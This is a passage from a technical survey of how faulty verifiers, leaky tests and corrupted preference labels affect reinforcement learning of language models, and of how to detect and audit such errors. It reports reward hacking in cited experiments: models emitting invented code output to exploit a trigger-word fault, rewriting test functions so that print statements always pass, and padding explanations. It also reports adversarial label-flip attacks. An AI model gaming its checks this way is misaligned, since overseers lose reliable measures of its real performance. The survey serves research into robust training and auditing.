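The two words had different effects because the models used them in different kinds of response. Responses with "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while those with "python" contained Python-like code followed by an invented output. In both cases, once nearly every response contained the trigger, nearly every reward was 1 and the advantages vanished. The "Certainly" model stopped improving at that point, but by then the "python" model had already unlearned the arithmetic.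 The plateau is also a smaller achievement than it appears, because sampling the untrained Qwen model less randomly raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

The fault did less damage when it fired only some of the time. When the "python" fault fired for 80% of responses containing the word, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the fault fired half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a sound checker. In that case, wrong answers with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, while right answers always earned 1 and so had the larger advantage.

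Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because a model can learn to avoid whatever causes them. One faulty checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To explain why some triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated the advantage of each response before training, using the exact checker, and averaged it over the responses that contain the trigger. This conditional advantage is positive if the trigger tends to appear in right answers and negative if it tends to appear in wrong ones. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's responses.

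| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct answers, and accuracy plateaued. When the conditional advantage was negative, frequent phrases tended to cause collapse and rare ones tended to disappear. The phrase "reason step by" led the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering, while "let me verify" disappeared from its responses.

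In Rad's equations, when a prompt has several kinds of right response, GRPO favours whichever kind is most common at the start, because the growth of each kind depends on its current probability. An exploit that the verifier always accepts earns the same reward as a right response, so GRPO should favour it too if it starts out more common. An experiment by Moya and colleagues fits this prediction. At the start, 30.5% of their model's responses were right and about 39% were wrong but accepted by the verifier. After training on only 320 responses, acceptance had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen to 2.2%. J was about 0.44 at the start, a value at which random errors would only have slowed learning.

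The race is only a rough guide because it treats different kinds of response as unrelated. In a real network, training on one response changes the probability of many others, so a rare trigger that accompanies right answers can become more common as they do.

A lower initial error rate can even make the outcome worse. Egashira's team changed the checker that accepted nearly right answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but final accuracy was lower than with the original checker, especially for OLMo. The likely reason is that the one-sided fault rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. The same fault can have different effects on different models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word did not harm it.

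Repeating the main runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter set of runs with a 32-billion-parameter model. But all these experiments used arithmetic tasks and planted faults, and real verifiers may have several faults that interact.

### Training on leaky code tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined the natural errors of a test suite that developers use. The study preregistered its main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them. It compared two ways of rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP programming tasks. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps without a KL penalty. The study then scored all the trained models on 292 new tasks using the larger set of tests.

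The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the new tasks, they scored 0.20 points lower than the others, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points the author had set as the largest harmless loss. But training raised scores by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be over a third of the benefit.

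An audit that took little compute predicted which tasks would produce false rewards. Before training, the author drew 16 programs per task from the base model and calculated what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that went to such programs during training, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. On the tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others.

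The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Only about half of these programs were wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the larger test set. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single exploit. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made rather than leading them to learn new ones.

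Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. Extending their training to 800 steps did not make false rewards grow either, although the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The experiments covered only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and a single family of tasks. Larger models or longer tasks could give different results.

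### Why the findings differ

The random errors in Rad's experiments, the leaky tests and Egashira's triggers differ in whether a behavior that earns a wrong reward on one prompt also earns it on others. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. A wrong program that passes a leaky test for one task usually earns nothing on the next, so rewarding it does little to push training in a consistent direction. Egashira's trigger word "python" earned a reward on every sum, so all those updates pushed the model in the same direction.

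Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion by comparing training outcomes across studies. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Wrong reference answers drawn from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. In contrast, an AI judge that accepted some empty responses caused 5 of 10 runs to collapse within about 170 steps, mostly to empty output.

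The model also has to be able to learn the exploit. The survey includes a test in which models could overwrite the code that graded them, and only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. A developer can therefore calculate a high threshold for random error, but no single initial rate of exploitable error is safe across triggers. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers still lack a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the one for random errors.

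### Errors that do no harm, or help

Some reward errors have no effect on training, and a few speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. If responses share no features, each response's log-probability rises or falls, relative to the others, in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. A bad response whose wrong score is still below the initial average therefore does not become more likely.

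The same rule can stall training at a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the best and mediocre responses are 1.62 and 1.42. The rule multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so the mediocre response gains about 17 times as fast as the best one. Once the mediocre response dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best response gains slowly because its advantage is small and its probability is tiny. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

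If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one, so this large error helps. Wrongly giving a bad response a moderately high score is harmful even when it does not lead to reward hacking, because training can stall at that response for a long time.

Developers face this choice when they decide whether to give partial credit, as the coding assistant's reward does by counting the fraction of tests passed. Shang's team trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easier one if it got half credit for each, but could learn both if only full success was rewarded. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

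Errors that rarely change which response scores higher should also do little harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered, so the team knew the true quality of every explanation. One faulty verifier could not tell three related features apart. Two models trained on it scored 0.844 and 0.806, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for two trained on the exact reward. The paper classes this fault as harmless, which seems too lenient given the second run's score.

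Another verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. The models learned to pad their explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In tests before training, this verifier had preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time, compared with 3% for the verifier that confused related features. Random noise could produce a rate as high as 31%, but it weakened learning without causing padding. The direction of the errors and the model's ability to exploit them mattered as well as their frequency.

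### When honest reward is scarce

An exploit's success also depends on how much reward honest work earns, because the two compete. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems. They let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests but did not prompt them to.

In all five runs of each model, hacking appeared, receded and returned. In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program could not pass. Over the next 15 steps or so, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always passed, and this strategy soon dominated.

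Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward for correct solutions. When the researchers switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and did not return to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and did return to it. They then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking returned sooner in both models.

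The opportunity to cheat stayed the same throughout, so the verifier's weakness alone did not determine the outcome. A developer who saw hacking decline after 10 steps would have been wrong to conclude that training had eliminated it. The danger is also greatest on hard problems, where honest success is rare and the developer most needs training to work.

### A breakdown point for a moving policy

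These results limit what a breakdown point calculated from the base policy can guarantee about training. The contaminated share is still at most Cε, as before. But best-of-N fixes the largest density ratio C at N, while training can keep increasing it. If ε is 0.1% and training makes an exploit nearly universal, C reaches about 1,000 and the bound allows a contaminated share of 100%.

The number of responses sampled in training gives some idea of which exploits a run might find. Each of Egashira's runs sampled 128,000 responses. If the policy did not change, an exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear at least once in 72% of such runs. An audit of a few hundred responses from the base policy would almost certainly miss it.

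Shang and colleagues prove something closer to a safe initial rate, but it shrinks very quickly as training continues. Suppose that, in their simplified model, every response has a feature vector of length 1 and the reward errors have size 1. Over one unit of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), the errors cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than one percentage point if the affected responses start with a total probability below about one in a million. Over two units, the limit on that starting probability is about four in 100 billion. These conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so real training may tolerate more.

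A developer can still use the breakdown calculation during training by treating each checkpoint as a new base policy with its own ε and limiting how far the next stage may move from that checkpoint.

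## Learning a reward from partly corrupted preference data

A learned reward model inherits errors from the people who label its training data, and methods from robust statistics can limit the effect of those errors. This section uses ρ for the label corruption rate, which is ε in most papers, because ε already stands for the contamination rate of responses. The methods and theorems below are published, but the worked examples and numerical limits on the guarantees are short calculations from the published formulas.

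### Fitting a reward to comparisons

An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

and r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. For each training pair, the margin m is the reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(m), which is small when labelled winners score much higher than labelled losers.

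Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the earlier formula for the KL-penalized policy for the reward gives r = τ log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, where π is the policy's probability for the response and π_ref is the reference policy's. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the margin becomes

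m = τ log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − τ log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))

and the developer can minimize the same loss by adjusting the policy directly.

A flipped label changes the sign of the margin m in both methods. Each training step pushes a pair's margin upwards with a weight of σ(−m). If the label is correct and the margin is 4, the weight is 0.018. Flipping the label makes the margin −4 and the weight 0.982, so the pair pulls about 55 times as hard, in the wrong direction. In a log-linear policy, log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the fact that for these policies a flip changes the pair's gradient by τ times the feature difference between the two responses, at every stage of training.

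### Swapping labels at random

Random flips can leave the ranking of responses intact, as calculated earlier, but they shrink the margins. If 90% of annotators prefer A, the margin is 2.20, and flipping 20% of labels at random reduces it to 1.05. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the margin halves at a flip rate ρ of 8% for pairs on which 99% of annotators agree, 19% for pairs with 90% agreement, and 25% for near ties.

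*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this effect on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, which has 160,800 training pairs. The average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for training DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and when 32.6% were swapped for Gemma-2-2B (two billion parameters). The second figure is higher than the idealized calculation allows, so a real model's margins do not depend only on how often annotators agree. The swaps also added to the errors already in the data, which Wu estimates at 10–15%.

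Swapping 10%, 20% and 30% of labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. These small drops understate the damage, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. At 30%, the model reversed its preference on 20.4% of the test pairs, so about 12.5% must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. The test labels are also unreliable, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time.

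Halving every margin does not cause a breakdown, however, because best-of-N still picks the same responses and KL-penalized training behaves as though the penalty τ had doubled. Wu also tested best-of-N on 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, using the reward model trained on unswapped labels as the standard. At 50% swaps, selection was no better or worse than a random draw, although the corrupted model's own scores still rose with N. Because the standard was another reward model, the test shows lost agreement with that model rather than lost true value.

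Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People are also most likely to mislabel close comparisons, and asking them to explain their choices may not catch the mistakes. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 crowd workers compared responses and then justified their choices. On some trials, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time.

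### Redescending losses

The influence function, the rate at which a tiny amount of contamination changes a result, shows why DPO is vulnerable. Suppose that a fraction t of the training data consists of copies of one bad pair. Training stops where the average gradient is zero:

(1 − t)∇L(θ) + t∇ℓ(θ) = 0

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the average loss on the clean data and ℓ is the loss on the bad pair. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 0, where ∇L is zero, gives

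influence = −H⁻¹∇ℓ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. For DPO,

∇ℓ = −τ σ(−m) × (∇log π(winner) − ∇log π(loser))

As a flipped label becomes more implausible, its weight in the DPO gradient, σ(−m), approaches 1. If the gradients of log π are bounded, the label's influence is also bounded but does not shrink toward zero, much like an outlier's influence on the median.

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) look for a loss with a stronger property, called redescending, which means that a point's influence returns to zero as the point becomes more extreme. They prove that DPO and four of its variants, including two designed to be provably robust, lack this property. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each pair's influence by σ(m)^γ, where γ is a tuning parameter they usually set to 2.

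| Margin of the labelled winner | Weight under DPO | Weight under Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.0000001 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

The two losses treat plausible labels almost identically once the margin is large, but Hölder-DPO gives almost no weight to a label to which the model assigns very low probability. In practice, the training loss replaces an integral with an average over the data, which also multiplies the weight by σ(−m). With γ = 1, the training loss equals the squared error (1 − σ(m))² minus a constant. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, use the same squared error with a different formula for the margin. They point out that the squared error on one bad label is at most 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. Their guarantee under Huber's model of label corruption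 does not require rewards to be linear in known features.

In one set of tests, models were trained on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of its labels flipped, and GPT-4 compared their answers with the dataset's preferred answers. GPT-4 chose Ministral-8B's answers 63.1% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% of the time when it was trained with DPO. For the larger NeMo-12B, the figures were 64.7% and 60.2%.

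A redescending loss has a drawback: a correct label that contradicts a mistaken model loses its influence too. The theory also assumes that an accurate model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is false for close comparisons. If 60% of annotators prefer A, an accurate model gives a label in favour of B a probability of 40%, whether that label is a mistake or an honest opinion. The influence function also describes only infinitesimal contamination, so the redescending property gives no guarantee at any particular positive ρ.

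### Estimating the corruption rate

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate ρ without any trusted labels. Their formula simplifies to

1 − mean(σ) × mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ))

where σ is the probability that the model gives each label, and the means are over the training data. If every correct label has the same probability and every flipped one has a probability of zero, the formula gives exactly the flipped fraction. The method then flags that fraction of the pairs, starting with the least probable labels.

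However, the estimate is above zero whenever the probabilities vary, so it cannot distinguish wrong labels from hard comparisons. If half the labels have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, the estimate with γ = 2 is 7% even if nobody has flipped a label.

On film-review text with known flips, the estimates were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2, and 93% of the flagged pairs had been flipped. With γ = 6, the estimate was 41%, but that share fell to 83%. A developer would already need to know ρ to choose the best γ.

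For Anthropic's data without added flips, the estimated contamination rate was about 25%. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. The flagged pairs therefore harmed training, but they weren't necessarily mislabelled. In many of them, both responses gave the information sought by a harmful request that a model should refuse, and the rankings were inconsistent.

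In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treated only 1.2% of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons as outliers. The twentyfold gap is probably due more to the two methods and their tuning than to the number of wrong labels.

### Three other defenses

R3M, by Bukharin and colleagues, gives each pair an adjustable offset that can account for a wrong label. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) instead discard the pairs that fit worst, refit the reward and repeat. Yang and colleagues remove the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels had been flipped, without trying to identify which ones were.

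| Defense | Main assumptions | Guarantee | When the guarantee becomes empty | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M offsets | Few wrong labels, each with an offset of limited size | Reward error vanishes with more data if ρ also falls to zero | ρ above 1.3% at best | Negligible |
| Discarding the worst-fitting pairs | Known limit on ρ; linear rewards; training pairs vary in every feature | Policy's shortfall is roughly proportional to ρ | ρ above 0.08% at best with 1,000 features | Repeated fitting, then a robust planning algorithm |
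| Removing high-impact pairs | Known limit on the number of flips; log-linear policy | Parameters stay close to those learned from clean labels | ρ above 0.13% in an example with 384 features | One calculation before training; loss of good pairs |

These limits come from worst-case bounds, and the methods may work at much higher rates.

R3M adds an offset δ to each pair's margin, with a penalty of λ|δ|. If the margin is below log(1/λ − 1), the best offset raises it to that level. Otherwise, the best offset is zero. A pair's weight in training therefore never exceeds λ, which limits the influence of bad labels but doesn't remove it. With λ = 0.2, a flipped pair with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.98.

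With unlimited data, R3M's theorem bounds the average squared error in reward differences by 16ρ/c². Here c = 1/(2 + e^a + e^(−a)) and a = √(2B) + C, where B bounds the sum of the squared rewards and C bounds the size of the offsets. The squared error cannot exceed 8B anyway, so the theorem's bound adds no information when ρ is above c²B/2. This threshold is 0.3% for B = C = 1 and at most 1.3% for any B and C.

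The theorem also uses a penalty so large that the offsets have no effect. Each unit of offset adds 1 to the objective but lowers the pair's loss by less than 1, so the best offset is always zero and R3M reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The evidence for the offsets therefore comes from the experiments. On unmodified human data, Claude 3 Sonnet preferred the trained Llama-2 7B model to its starting point on 64.1% of dialogue prompts when training used the offsets, up from 59.9% with DPO. For summaries, the share rose from 57.7% to 62.1%.

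Both R3M and ordinary training performed poorly when simulated annotators reversed the 25% of robot-movement comparisons with the clearest winners. Across three tasks, policies from ordinary training earned 8–21% of the return achieved by training on the true reward, and policies from R3M earned 16–26%. Wu found that similar reversals did little damage to reward models for text, so it is unclear which comparisons most need protection.

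Mandal and colleagues allow an adversary to alter the responses as well as the labels. After fitting the reward, they choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. The guarantee depends on coverage, which is how much the training pairs vary in the features that matter. If they vary by at least ξ in every direction, the policy's shortfall is roughly proportional to ρ, but the theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ρ. For single responses whose 1,000-feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 0.004, so ρ cannot exceed 0.08%.

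Weaker coverage conditions give weaker guarantees. If the data cover only the directions that the desired policy needs, the shortfall grows like the fourth root of ρ, which is 0.32 at ρ = 1%, before constants. The method also has to run its planning algorithm about d⁵/ρ³ times for d features, or about 100 billion times with just 10 features and ρ = 1%. A third condition gives a bound on the shortfall proportional to √ρ and requires far fewer runs.

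*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) obtains a √ρ bound with a much simpler method when only the labels are corrupt. Zhou, Wu and Orabona also found an error in an earlier proof by Mandal's team, which left out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The July 2026 version of Mandal's paper includes an exponential factor.

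In Yang's method, the potential damage from a flip is τ times the feature distance between the two responses, so the developer can rank all the pairs before training. The method removes the top K, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Yang and colleagues bound the effect on the parameters by dividing the largest possible gradient error by the loss's smallest curvature. Suppose that τ = 1, the model uses 384 features, every pair has a feature distance of 1, and training never moves the parameters more than 1 from their reference values. Two sets of trained parameters can then differ by at most 2. The curvature is at most 0.25/384, so the bound exceeds 2 once ρ passes about 0.13%. This calculation assumes that removing the pairs introduces no error.

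The simplest form of the gradient bound with trimming is never better than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K largest impacts divided by the number of pairs. Trimming helps only if the removed pairs contain little information that the remaining pairs lack.

In one experiment, an attacker flipped the 30% of labels with the highest impact. Trimming reduced the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the best case for the defense, because trimming removed exactly the pairs the attacker had flipped. Against an attack designed to push the model towards a chosen policy, trimming combined with regularization gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for regularization alone. When the attacker could flip fewer labels, the defense sometimes introduced more error than it prevented.

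### Influence functions as detectors of biased labels

None of these methods can detect a bias that most annotators share, because the biased labels then look normal. A small set of trusted comparisons can help. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculate how giving each training pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on such a set. A pair is suspect if giving it more weight would raise the loss.

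They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons after flipping some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. The trusted sets contained pairs in which the better response was concise or free of flattery. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one.

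| Bias | Labels flipped | Trusted pairs | AUC with influence functions | AUC of other scoring methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.56% | 2,629 | 0.80 | About 0.6 |
| Sycophancy | 4.17% | 171 | 0.71 | About 0.6 |

The other scoring methods used the model's confidence or a pair's distance from the trusted pairs. At the same false-positive rate, influence functions also found more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

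An AUC of 0.80 is still too low for automatic cleaning. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 80% of the length-biased flips (about 790 pairs) would also flag about 5,100 unflipped pairs. The scores are more useful for choosing which pairs people should check. When annotators reviewed the 100 most suspicious pairs in the original data, they judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

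As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62. The trusted set must also target a particular bias, so the developer must already suspect that bias. Min's team makes the calculation practical by compressing each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs takes about 11 hours, compared with 29 for the earlier method they built on.

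### Correct labels and unfamiliar responses

Even with perfect labels, a reward model must extrapolate to unfamiliar responses and may overrate them. Zhou, Wu and Orabona's error bounds account for this with a coverage factor, √κ, that remains when ρ is zero. Here κ is the largest ratio, over all feature directions, of the variance in a policy's responses to the variance in the training pairs. If optimization produces 100 times as much variance in some direction as the training pairs had, the error bound is at least 10 times as large as with κ = 1. If the training pairs never varied in that direction, there is no bound. DPO is more vulnerable to poor coverage than methods that choose a policy cautiously, because its bound requires good coverage for every policy it might learn, not just the desired one.

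A reward model can also have preferences that no label supports. When Wu swapped half the labels, leaving no information in them, the trained model still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model for the coding assistant on correctly labelled comparisons of programs, none of which contains memorised test answers. The data contain no information about how to score memorised answers, so regularized training may give that feature a weight of zero. A program that prints memorised answers would then score as well as a sound program with the same clear names and helpful comments. No method for cleaning labels could correct this error, because none of the labels is wrong.

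## Detecting contamination and estimating its rate

Even a reward model trained on clean labels can overrate some responses, and the tolerance calculations need an estimate of how many. A developer cannot get that estimate from the reward itself, so every detection method relies on another source of information about true value. The methods differ in how much that source costs and how often it is wrong. The detection limits below are published theorems. The audit sizes and the bounds derived from them come from short calculations using standard statistics.

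### The limits of verifier feedback

Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of a model's programs. The accepted programs might all be right, or half of them might be wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in either case, so the model receives the same rewards and updates and then writes the same programs. Moya and colleagues prove that, with a fixed verifier, the training record therefore has the same distribution in both cases, even though it includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. An alarm computed from this record goes off equally often in both cases, so one that catches 90% of contaminated runs also goes off in 90% of the matching clean ones.

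We can know that some accepted responses are wrong without knowing which ones. For any labelling of the accepted responses as right or wrong, the opposite labelling fits the record equally well. A monitor that judges a particular accepted response is therefore wrong with probability at least one half under one of the two labellings.

The same swap also limits control of errors, because an update that makes wrong accepted responses rarer under one labelling makes right ones rarer under the other. No adjustment based only on the record can therefore guarantee fewer wrong accepted responses without risking fewer right ones. A KL penalty is an adjustment of this kind, since it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The earlier label-free stopping rule avoids this limit only by assuming that right answers have the higher mean score.

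The proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Dropping this assumption adds possible labellings without removing any, so the limits still hold. The limits apply to guarantees that cover every labelling consistent with the verdicts, but outside knowledge can rule out some of these labellings. For example, a programmer who sees a list of memorised test answers knows that the program is wrong because they know what the task requires.

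### When the hacked share grows

Moya's team calls a wrong response that the verifier accepts a hack, and the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks the hacked share, q. For each group of responses, one direction in parameter space raises the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients in these directions for hacks, right responses and rejected ones. Under exact gradient training, the hacked share grows when

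(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive when changes that favour right responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over right responses. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and increases with q if the gradients stay the same, so hacks can become easier to reinforce as they spread.

The team tested the condition on a simulated one-step task with known correct answers. At the start, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q, so the hacked share should grow only if it begins above 25%. When the share began at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When it began at 50%, correctness fell throughout. When it began at 30%, correctness rose at first because higher acceptance outweighed the shift towards hacks, and then fell.

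The 25% threshold is specific to that task. When the researchers changed the features of the rejected responses so that leakage was −3, correctness kept improving from the same starting share of 30%. A developer cannot calculate leakage without knowing which responses are right, so the condition is more useful for explaining growth afterward than for predicting it.

### How many responses to audit

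An audit reveals the true value of one response and so rules out every labelling that disagrees with it. If a fraction ε of responses is contaminated, a random sample of n responses contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)^n. Reducing this probability to 5% takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) audits, which is 2,995 for ε = 0.001. If all the contamination lies in the top-scoring 1% of responses, the rate there is 10%, and 29 random audits within that group are enough. Scoring thousands of responses to find the top 1% usually takes much less work than auditing them.

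The developer can estimate ε from audits of high scorers by multiplying the contaminated fraction by the group's share of all responses. Suppose 6 of 200 audited responses from the top 1% are contaminated. The estimated rate in that group is 3%, which contributes 0.03% to ε. The 95% upper limit on the group's rate is 5.8%, which would contribute 0.058%. Contamination among lower-scoring responses would add to both the 0.03% and the 0.058%.

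Random audits that find no contamination give only an upper limit on its rate. After n such audits, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That is 1% after 300 audits and 0.1% after 3,000.

A developer can estimate the contamination rate across the whole distribution by auditing each response with a known probability and counting each contaminated response found as one divided by that probability. For example, the developer might audit all of the 100 highest-scoring responses out of 10,000 and each of the others with probability 1%. A contaminated response found in the top 100 then counts once, and one found elsewhere counts 100 times. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because each contaminated response found outside the top 100 adds one percentage point to the estimated rate.

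Often the developer needs to know only the share of contaminated responses after optimization, and low-scoring responses have little effect on that share. Suppose a developer using best-of-100 ranks the responses to each prompt, audits 100 responses from each of two groups, and finds no contamination.

| Rank by score | Clean audits | Upper limit on the group's contamination rate | Most the group can add to the contaminated share |
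|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Next 4% | 100 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Bottom 95% | 0 | 100% | 0.6% |

In the first two rows, the last column is the product of the upper limit, the group's size and its largest density ratio, which is 100 for the top group and 37 for the next. The bottom group needs no audits because it supplies the winner only when all 100 draws come from it, which happens 0.6% of the time. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The contaminated share is therefore at most 9.6%, well below the break-even share of 33% in the earlier example with normal scores and L = 5. If the developer had instead used the 200 audits on random responses, clean results would show only that ε is at most 1.5%, which allows a contaminated share as high as 78%.

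The audits should also cover many prompts. If one prompt in a hundred has a broken verifier, an audit of 10 prompts has a 10% chance of including a broken one, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. Iyengar's SPLIT method uses results from all tasks to estimate how false-positive rates vary, typically with 8 to 64 labelled responses per task.

Some contamination is too rare to appear in the sample. If it affects one response in 100,000 and the developer scores 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them is contaminated, in which case auditing cannot detect the problem, however the developer chooses which responses to audit. This hardly matters for best-of-100, which would select a contaminated response at most 0.1% of the time, but a policy could still learn the exploit during training.

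Auditors make mistakes too. If they miss one contaminated response in five, every upper limit rises by a quarter.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya's team also uses audits to change the training update. Each step of their method has four parts:

1. Audit each accepted response with a known probability.
2. From the hacks found, estimate the direction that raises the total probability of hacks. Each hack counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being audited.
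3. Remove the part of this direction that lies along the reward gradient.
4. Subtract what remains from the ordinary update.

The third step, projection, keeps acceptance growing at the same rate for that moment. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, any reduction in hacks then produces an equal increase in correct responses. If it rejects some, hacks and total correctness could both fall.

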